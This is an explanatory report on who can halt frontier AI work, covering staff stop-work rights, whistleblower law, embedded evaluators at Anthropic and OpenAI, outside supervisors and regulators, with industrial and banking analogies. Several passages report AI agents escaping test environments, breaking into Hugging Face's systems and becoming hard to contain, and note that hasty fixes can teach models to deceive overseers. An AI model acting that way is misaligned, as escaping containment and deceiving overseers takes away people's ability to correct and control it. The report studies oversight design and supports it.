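Insurance could go further if the law made the company liable for all the harm it caused. Suppose an insurer covered the $1.4 billion that now falls on outsiders and charged exactly what it expected to pay. At a 10% risk, the premium would be $140 million. The release would then lose the company $100 million on average, the same as society's loss, and the company would stop the release if the risk were above 5%. The insurer would have to be able to estimate the risk and pay the claims, and both are difficult for a new kind of disaster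 that could injure thousands of people. An insurer might therefore need outside evaluators as much as a regulator does.

Computing suppliers have an advantage over other funders because they often serve several laboratories. Fried and Reiter doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do much good, since competitors will take up the profitable projects they abandon. A chip maker that imposed the same safety condition on all its customers would reduce this problem, but it would risk losing orders to a supplier with looser conditions. Google has a further conflict of interest because it develops frontier models itself. If it cut off Anthropic's computing power on safety grounds, it would also hold back a competitor, so an outside supervisor would have to decide whether the condition had been met.

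## The case for letting technical staff stop work

Technical staff usually see a fault first. Chief executives, directors, trustees and lenders who attach safety conditions to their loans have to learn about it from somebody else. If technical staff can only warn, the work continues until they persuade someone to stop it, and that person may gain from carrying on. The engineers who opposed the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, for example, had no authority to delay it.

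When technical staff can only warn about a risk, the system keeps running until an executive finds time to consider the warning and decides to act. If staff can halt the system themselves, it stays off until someone justifies restarting it, so an executive who avoids the question delays her own product.

Letting engineers stop work can be effective even if they do not make the final decision. Factories and building sites have long let workers pause a job while someone more senior decides what to do next.

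### Toyota's andon cord

A worker on a Toyota assembly line who notices a fault pulls the andon cord, or in some plants presses a button, and a team leader comes to help. Production continues if they can fix the fault. If they can't, according to Toyota UK, the line pauses until they have solved the problem and a second pull restarts it. The line stops only if the fault outlasts the time allowed for that job, according to the manufacturing blog LeanBlog (2024). Even then, only one segment stops, because buffers between segments let the others keep running.

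Writers on AI often describe a more drastic design. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that any worker can pull the cord and "stop the whole factory". The milder design, in which a pull starts a countdown and work stops unless someone deals with the problem in time, may suit AI better. The worker does not have to be certain before she pulls the cord, and the team leader cannot keep the line moving by ignoring her.

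OpenAI's rule for security alerts gives staff 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false. Anthropic has built a tool that blocks a model's apparent attempts to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a human, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Software raises the alarm in both cases. OpenAI set no similar deadline for answering an alarm raised by an employee.

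Workers who have a cord may not pull it. LeanBlog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) cites a 2007 BBC report of about 2,000 pulls a week at one Toyota plant and about two at Ford. A difference in the number of faults is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The Shingo Institute's *Psychological Safety* says that Toyota treats pulling the cord as part of the job, and warns that other companies cannot get the same benefits by copying the cord alone.

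### Stop-work authority

Employers in construction, manufacturing and other hazardous industries often give workers stop-work authority, which lets them halt a task they consider unsafe without fear of punishment. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld workers' right to refuse to do a task themselves when they reasonably fear death or serious injury, but US law gives them no right to shut down the site.

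Ontario, Canada, has a procedure for reviewing such refusals. The worker first reports the danger to a supervisor, who investigates. If the worker still has reasonable grounds to think the work is unsafe, a government inspector investigates and gives a written decision. In the meantime, the employer may offer the job to someone else, but the Ontario Ministry of Labour's *Right to refuse or to stop work* specifies that the employer must tell the new worker about the refusal. An AI laboratory could adopt the same rule, allowing a manager to reassign a training run that a researcher had refused to start only after telling the replacement why the researcher refused.

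An engineer has less personal reason to stop work than a roofer does, which weakens the comparison. A roofer who stops work protects herself and her crew, while an engineer who halts a training run mostly protects strangers.

### Why workers hesitate

Studies of physical work suggest that a written right to stop is only a small part of what leads people to stop. In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) found that stopping depends on procedural, social and technical circumstances as well as an individual's willingness.

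Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, studied workers at a water utility. The workers often stopped, but as part of deciding how to do the job rather than to prevent accidents, and rarely because of a formal procedure. AI engineers may likewise interrupt training runs routinely for technical reasons. If so, a formal right to stop work would matter mainly when stopping would make somebody miss a deadline.

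Safety specialists describe several deterrents to stopping work. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, lists being new to the job or the crew, intimidation, and pressure from colleagues who have always done the task the same way. The magazine Safety+Health adds the bystander effect, in which each witness leaves it to the others to speak. That could be a particular problem in a large training run with many people watching the same data. The Shingo Institute distinguishes fear from futility, since staff who no longer expect punishment may still keep quiet because "nothing ever changes".

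These accounts are based on practitioners' experience rather than measurement, and none is about AI laboratories. They suggest that, besides promising not to punish staff who stop work, a laboratory should rehearse halts and tell staff what came of each one.

### A pause protocol for an AI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) applies these ideas to a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all cognitive areas. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run by going through only one person, a designated senior colleague who would carry out the instruction. Senior staff would take turns in this role and avoid contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

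The longer the pause lasts, the more senior the person who must approve it. The times below are illustrative.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides whether the pause continues |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | The designated colleague stops the run | The employee who asked for the halt |
| Within an hour | The employee justifies the halt to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams | More senior staff |
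| Several hours later | If the threat is credible, the case goes to the board and a senior government official | The board |
| Before training resumes | Technical teams present a safety case showing that resuming would not pose an intolerable risk | The board |

The last stage could greatly prolong a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so if every restart required one, a junior employee's one-hour pause might last for years. The protocol therefore depends on senior staff resolving most alarms before they reach the board. But she also warns against hasty repairs, which can teach a model to deceive its overseers instead of behaving better.

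An employee might also sabotage the project while claiming to protect it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that staff could instead request a pause, which the compliance or risk team would have to review quickly. A one-hour review would be fast enough if serious harm took days to develop, but not if it took minutes. She considers an immediate halt the more cautious policy, since requiring senior approval after an hour limits what a saboteur can do.

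A government project with no domestic competitors could accept such pauses more easily than a private laboratory, whose board may also include people who gain from restarting. Adopting the protocol would let staff force a decision, but the board would still make it.

A simpler version could work in the hospital example. The data scientist who noticed the drift could suspend the triage model until the end of the shift, and the nurses would rank patients by hand. To switch the model back on sooner, the clinical director would first have to look at the missed cases.

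### Protection for staff who speak out

Protected disclosure is weaker than the power to stop work. It lets staff report a danger without losing their jobs, but whoever receives the report decides whether to act.

In June 2024, 13 people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, asked AI companies for a "right to warn" about risks. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reported their claim that companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law mainly covers illegal acts, and that many of the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal. They wanted anonymous ways to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and an end to contracts that forbid criticism.

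California granted part of this in its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Developers of frontier models may not punish or silence "covered employees" who report a breach of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what she reports. She can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If she shows in court that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

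Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Quarterly reporting is too slow to stop a training run that lasts two weeks. The Act also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and many of the engineers who build the models.

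Since August 2, 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They may go straight to an authority, and may go public if the authority fails to act in time or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. An employer that then punishes them must prove it had another reason. But the report must concern a breach of the law, so an engineer who considers a lawful training run reckless may have no protection.

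Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report legal violations, security vulnerabilities, or failures to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. The bill lapses unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

Hastings-Woodhouse considers some of the wording shared by the federal bill and California's Act hard to satisfy, because experts disagree about how likely AI disasters are and when they might occur. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. She also recommends a process like the one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews technical objections. In her version,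 a representative could speak for the employee so that the employee stays anonymous. The panel would have to resolve the dispute, whereas managers can ignore a report.

### The Coxon resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and his former employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to be first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

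Some colleagues who stayed at Anthropic agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. If he is right, senior people have already heard the warnings, and the obstacle is what they can or will do about them.

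Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". It pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, and said it supported industry-wide ways to slow releases when necessary, according to *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* (Koopman, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". They still differed over the remedy, as the technology blogger paddo notes in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that slowing the pace did not mean halting training. OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets.

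Critics said Coxon had exposed no specific wrongdoing. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that he named no project to shut down and supplied no documents. Coxon himself said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, though he feared that racing would lead companies to cut corners. His posts are therefore better evidence of what researchers believe than of wrongdoing by either company.

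Whistleblower law is a poor fit for a case like Coxon's. SB 53 does not protect public posts, and a pretraining researcher is probably not a covered employee. Coxon was also objecting to the normal and apparently lawful business of both companies. A right to pause a single training run would not have met his objection either, because he wanted different conditions for the whole industry.

Many other employees have asked for a way to slow down. In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (quoted in Willison, 2026). Amodei signed too, so the letter was a joint appeal by staff and management to an outside authority, rather than a demand that staff have the power to stop work.

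### Doubts about unreleased models

In November 2026 the news site Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees also told Axios they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

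OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Any staff power to stop work would therefore have to cover training and internal use as well as releases.

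The report shows that insiders who know the models well disagree about whether to repair them or stop building them. It does not establish how common these doubts are, because its two dozen sources are a small fraction of the two companies' staff, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter.

### When staff are wrong

With so much disagreement, giving every engineer a permanent veto would block many good releases. Suppose 100 engineers review a safe model, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one objects is

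1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A mistaken halt costs much less if it is short. In the earlier example, refusing a release costs the company $100 million, and the model might cause $2 billion of harm. Suppose a one-day halt costs $1 million, and the review that follows always recognises a real danger and prevents the harm. Counting everyone's losses, the halt is worthwhile if the chance of real danger exceeds 0.05%, while refusing the release requires a chance above 5%. An engineer can therefore reasonably stop work for a day on much weaker evidence than a permanent refusal would need.

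This advantage disappears if people can renew the halt indefinitely. A hundred one-day halts would harm the laboratory as much as giving up the release. A laboratory could let any employee call the first halt but require senior approval to renew it on the same evidence.

### When staff own shares

Employees may also be too reluctant to stop work. Many own shares in their employer, and most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023 unless the company reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. Suppose an engineer holds $3 million in shares, and cancelling a release would lower the share price by 5%. She would lose $150,000 if the release were cancelled, but much less if she called a one-day halt, which would barely affect the price.

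Leaving a company to speak freely can cost an employee their shares. Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). That makes it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise Anthropic's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, although he had criticised both companies. Few employees will make that sacrifice, and those who resign can no longer stop work at the company.

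### When staff see only part of the picture

An engineer may not know that another team has already fixed a fault, or that a small anomaly is part of a larger attack. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. A right to stop work would not have helped, because the engineers saw no reason to use it. A rule like Toyota's, that workers ask for help when in doubt, might have brought in someone who could connect the traffic with other signs.

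After an engineer stops work, reviewers can consider information the engineer lacked, including the benefits that a halt would delay. But reviewers with a conflict of interest may restart dangerous work the next day, even if they know everything the engineer knew.

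## The case for an outside supervisor with power to halt

When an engineer halts work, the people who review that decision usually lose something if the work stays stopped. Even OpenAI's foundation owns a large part of the company it oversees. Anthropic's trustees have no stake in Anthropic, but their main power is to choose directors. Supporters of outside supervision conclude that the decision should be checked by someone who gains nothing from a release, can stop it, and cannot be dismissed by the company.

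An outside supervisor could also hold several laboratories to the same rule. In the earlier example, the fear of losing $200 million of business to a competitor raised the company's threshold for stopping from a 16.7% risk of harm to 50%. If the supervisor would also halt the competitor's model for the same fault, the company would no longer fear that loss, and its threshold would fall back to 16.7%. The supervisor would then only have to correct for the remaining difference between 16.7% and society's threshold of 5%.

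### Why evaluators moved inside the laboratories

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research pointed out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which began much earlier in development. A dangerous model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it. The size of the risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which nobody can judge from the model alone. Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, was trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to gain from the argument.

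An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI lab with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators permanently and pointed to bank supervision as a model. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

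METR relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It refuses donations from employees of frontier laboratories. But the laboratories give it large amounts of free access to their models, which it would otherwise have to buy.

METR had already criticised Anthropic in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the case for it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people at the company used its models, which METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests.

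With deeper access, METR questioned a more consequential judgement. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, accepts that the models covered by the company's August report posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers can see how far the conclusions depend on METR's word.

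### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI chose narrower arrangements. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms for the other two.

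| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with restrictions on using what employees tell them |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first assessment covers only that run |
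| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception | Six weeks, with no right to publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo's agreement does not allow OpenAI to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

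Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access, though Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI declined. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and it expected to deepen the arrangements, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise.

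Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 6% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by OpenAI employees and 32% from donations by Anthropic employees. Critics could therefore suspect it of going easy on OpenAI or of favouring its competitor Anthropic. Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests some independence, but Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

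The closest commercial tie is at Anthropic, which also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation, and Accenture is already the biggest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better, but neither existed yet.

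None of these evaluators appears to have the power to stop anything. Transluce has the most direct route to a body that does, because it will give its full, unredacted findings to the OpenAI foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. A warning could therefore reach the committee without passing through OpenAI's managers.

### What a right to publish can achieve

An evaluator who can only publish findings may still change a company's decision. In the earlier example, a release is worth 100 − 600p to the company, in millions of dollars, where p is the chance of harm. Suppose releasing despite a critical report would cost the company $50 million in lost customers. The release is then worth 50 − 600p, and the company's threshold for stopping falls from 16.7% to 8.3%. A loss of $70 million would lower the threshold to 5%, the same as society's.

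But if holding back would also lose the company $200 million of business to a competitor, the publicity would have to cost $270 million to have the same effect. Publication is therefore least likely to stop a release when laboratories are racing each other, and heavy redactions weaken it further. It also comes too late if the danger arises during training and the report appears afterwards.

### From evaluator to supervisor

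*Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, proposes turning the embedded evaluator into a supervisor. It argues that bank supervision works because banks cannot withhold a supervisor's pay, everyone knows what will follow an ignored warning, and the supervisor can eventually order the bank to act. An embedded evaluator with a right to publish has none of these advantages.

Laboratories would pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that none of them paid its own examiners. Under the proposed terms, large investors would also contribute, and no contributor could supply more than 20% of the money. The body would need at least five contributors, and if one withdrew in protest, the body would lose no more than a fifth of its income.

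A supervisor with a concern would take it to a named senior person in the laboratory, then to the board, and then to the independent body, each with a limited time to respond. The proposal does not specify the limits, but if each had 24 hours, a concern raised on Monday morning would get a final decision by Thursday morning, before a release planned for Friday. Three days is too long when AI agents are already attacking another company, so the proposal also includes a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend.

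The supervisor could block three kinds of action:

- starting a training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting AI agents act outside a sandbox, a closed environment for testing.

With a short list, laboratories know in advance what the supervisor can block, and she stays out of ordinary business decisions. But a laboratory could keep using a model internally after she had refused its release, as long as its agents stayed in the sandbox. She could also stop a training run from starting but not from continuing, although OpenAI's monitoring rules are based on the assumption that danger can appear partway through.

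One identifiable person would have the power to stop these actions. She would not report to the chief executive, and the laboratory could not dismiss her. The proposal follows a NASA standard that requires a separate team, with its own managers and budget, to check any software that could endanger astronauts' lives.

The supervisor would also have to explain her decisions. The proposal includes rules on what evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts, a right to a fast appeal, and a record of her decisions not to act. Without that record, nobody could tell whether a supervisor had found no dangers or ignored them.

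A resident supervisor would be too expensive for most organisations that use AI. One proposal is for smaller developers to share supervisory services. In the hospital example, an outside inspector could check once that the vendor switches off the triage model when the clinical director asks, and return only if the system or the contract changed.

### Publication first, then a contract, then a law

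Rosenbacke and colleagues ask each laboratory to take a first step before accepting this supervisor. It would publish who can stop its work, who can override those people, a summary of its major decisions, and the time it takes to build and check each model. A laboratory can do this alone because these disclosures show how it makes decisions without revealing how its technology works, and they do not require it to slow down.

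A stop is different because the first laboratory to accept it would be bound while its competitors carried on. Under the proposal, the stop would therefore be part of a contract that took effect only after a set number of laboratories had signed, as some treaties do. Each laboratory could then agree without fear of being the only one held back.

They concede that a contract is weakest when it is most needed, so they regard a law as the eventual goal and the contract as a way to develop expertise while legislators write it. A laboratory ordered to stop years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. Investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could make supervision a condition of doing business, but a laboratory could still refuse supervision if it found others willing to deal with it.

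Banking offers a precedent for this sequence. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks belonged to a clearing house, which examined its members when rumours spread, published its findings, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Public supervision came later. The comparison with AI is imperfect. A panic at one bank could quickly spread to the others, so each had a strong reason to want the others examined. An AI laboratory, by contrast, may gain customers when a competitor has an accident, unless the accident is bad enough to turn the public or the government against all of them.

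### What the European Commission can do

The European Union already has an outside supervisor with legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. TNW's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) describes fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's turnover stayed at its third-quarter 2026 rate for a year, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

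Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the source code. Article 93 allows it to ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses. Laboratories do not pay the Commission's staff and cannot dismiss them, so the Commission meets several of the conditions that Rosenbacke and colleagues set.

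The Commission's power over models still in development is less certain. TNW reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argued that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could keep a finished model out of Europe but could not stop the training run that made it dangerous.

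### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government has shown that an outsider can get a frontier model withdrawn, even though the country has no general law for licensing AI. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order under export controls, the rules that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic then withdrew two models and did not fully restore them until July 1.

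Anthropic complied with the halt even though it affected the company's most advanced products. This answers the objection that a company would simply ignore an outsider. But export controls depend on who receives a technology. A supervisor concerned with accidents would have to ask whether the model was dangerous regardless of who used it, and would also want power over training and internal use.

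That same month, an executive order had called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this is in practice a licensing system. A developer that has seen the government use export controls against a competitor may find it hard to treat a request as voluntary.

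### Boeing's 737 MAX

An outside supervisor with the power to halt achieves little if it relies on the company to do the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the power to keep Boeing's 737 MAX on the ground, but it let Boeing carry out much of the certification. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The FAA had understandable reasons to delegate. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the agency, which would have needed many more specialists to repeat their work. An AI supervisor would face the same pressure to let a laboratory test its own models, particularly if a new one appeared every few months.

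The FAA also hesitated once it had evidence of danger. According to the congressional committee that investigated the 737 MAX crashes, the agency estimated after the first one that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did. This suggests that several independent supervisors for AI would be worth some duplication, because one may act when another hesitates.

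Regulators delegated certification work for decades while flying became much safer, so a single aircraft does not show that delegation always fails. Delegation is more dangerous when the design is new and the company is in a hurry, and both conditions are common at frontier AI laboratories.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse collapsed over a weekend in March 2023, even though FINMA, Switzerland's financial regulator, did much of its own checking of the bank. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how FINMA expressed concerns about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest.

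FINMA's review of its own work, published that December, describes 108 on-site inspections between 2018 and 2022. The inspectors recorded 382 problems that needed action and classed 113 as high or critical risks. FINMA therefore knew a great deal about the bank's faults but could not get the managers to correct them in time.

FINMA's strongest power was to withdraw the bank's licence, but this was hard to use because closing such a large bank could have started the crisis FINMA wanted to prevent. FINMA later asked for powers between a warning and closure, including the right to fine banks, and for clearer rules on which senior managers are responsible for failures. An AI supervisor whose only sanction was to close a laboratory would face the same difficulty. If she could also delay a single training run by a week, she would find that power easier to use, and laboratories would take her warnings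 more seriously once she had used it.

### Capture

A supervisor may come to share the views of the company she oversees. Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, raises this objection to METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. Gyges argues that some of these ties are close enough that an accountant who had them would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

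METR's published criticism suggests that friendships have not silenced it. But a critical review hurts a friend less than a halted release would, so the criticism does not show that METR would stop a release if it could. Gyges's point about revocable authority also applies to any evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill, however independent its staff are.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose fixed terms and a waiting period before anyone can move between the supervisor's team and a laboratory. A long waiting period reduces the temptation to please a future employer, but it discourages the people who know most about frontier models from becoming supervisors. A supervisor that examined several laboratories would depend less on any one of them. METR has shown that such work is possible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models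 for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

A UN scientific panel on AI has listed another option, regulatory markets, in which AI companies would buy supervision from private firms that governments license and oversee. Competition might encourage those firms to develop better tests, but AI companies would also have reason to choose the most lenient firm. Enron chose and paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved its accounts before both firms collapsed. The arrangement therefore depends on governments being willing to revoke a supervisor's licence.

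### Dependence on the company for information

Supervisors get most of their information about a model from the laboratory that built it. Its staff can delay documents, share evidence selectively, or fail to notice what matters. OpenAI's engineers took from May to July 2026 to understand the network traffic that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. An outsider might have taken longer, or might have raised a question the engineers were no longer considering.

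Unlike an evaluator, a supervisor with the power to halt a release can use that power to obtain information. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that someone who knows little can still refuse every proposal. A laboratory that needs the supervisor's approval before a release has a commercial reason to answer her questions quickly. Transluce can only tell the public that OpenAI declined a request, while a supervisor could keep the model off the market until the company granted the request.

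Even with full access, a supervisor may be unable to reach a confident judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warns against assuming that outsiders can already "verify" or "audit" safety. Companies rarely make claims precise enough to test, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An AI supervisor would often have no standard comparable to the legal minimum for a bank's capital, so she would have to rely on her own opinion.

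Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that researchers can develop common standards. Until then, a supervisor who is uncertain has reason to prefer short halts to permanent bans. By the earlier figures, a supervisor who cannot tell whether the risk is 1% or 10% could justify a one-day halt but not yet a refusal. She would also need to plan how to use the day, since nobody learns whether the model is safe just by waiting.

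### Political misuse

A government could misuse the power to halt dangerous models. Officials might use it to punish a developer that had criticised them, help a competitor, or delay a release until the developer changed how its model answered political questions. They might also allow a dangerous model to be released because the armed forces wanted it.

Secrecy makes such abuse harder to detect. In November 2026 the US administration was refusing to release information on its framework for testing models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The refusal leaves outsiders unable to check whether officials applied the same standard to Anthropic, OpenAI and others, though it does not show that they treated any company unfairly.

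Supporters of a supervisor can reply that governments already have crude ways to stop AI, as the June withdrawal showed, and that a dedicated law could limit that power. The law could list the actions a supervisor may block, require written reasons, and make each stop expire unless the supervisor renewed it with evidence. Some details of a dangerous capability would have to stay secret, but the government could still publish each stop and its legal grounds.

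The supervisor could also be independent of ministers, as many central banks are. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that members of their independent body serve three-year terms and that only a majority of the other members can remove someone. This makes it harder for a government or a laboratory to dismiss a member for an unwelcome decision. But Fried and Reiter's objection to mission guardians then applies to supervisors too, because people whom no outsider can remove may misjudge the public interest for years. A quick appeal to a court would let a laboratory challenge a particular order to halt without giving the laboratory or the government power over the person who issued it.

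## Whether a power to stop is used when stopping is expensive

Stopping an AI system may one day cost the company billions of dollars, whoever has the authority to do it. One view is that formal power still matters in that situation, and that it influences decisions long before. A chief executive who knows that a committee can block a release has reason to fix the model's faults before asking for approval. The opposing view is that such powers fail once large sums are at stake. Stokel-Walker takes OpenAI's 2023 boardroom crisis as a sign that the mechanisms for overseeing AI companies "may not be as powerful as they appear".

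The two views lead to different expectations.

| What to look at | If formal power changes decisions | If it gives way to money |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive stops | Some happen, and last until someone has fixed the fault | Few happen, or they end when a deadline arrives |
| People who order a stop | They keep their posts | They lose their posts or their powers |
| Written rules | They stay in force when they begin to bind | The company rewrites them shortly before they would bind |

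Both views predict that public stops will be rare, either because managers bring safer proposals or because nobody dares to reject a proposal. The most informative cases are those in which someone tried to stop something the company badly wanted.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

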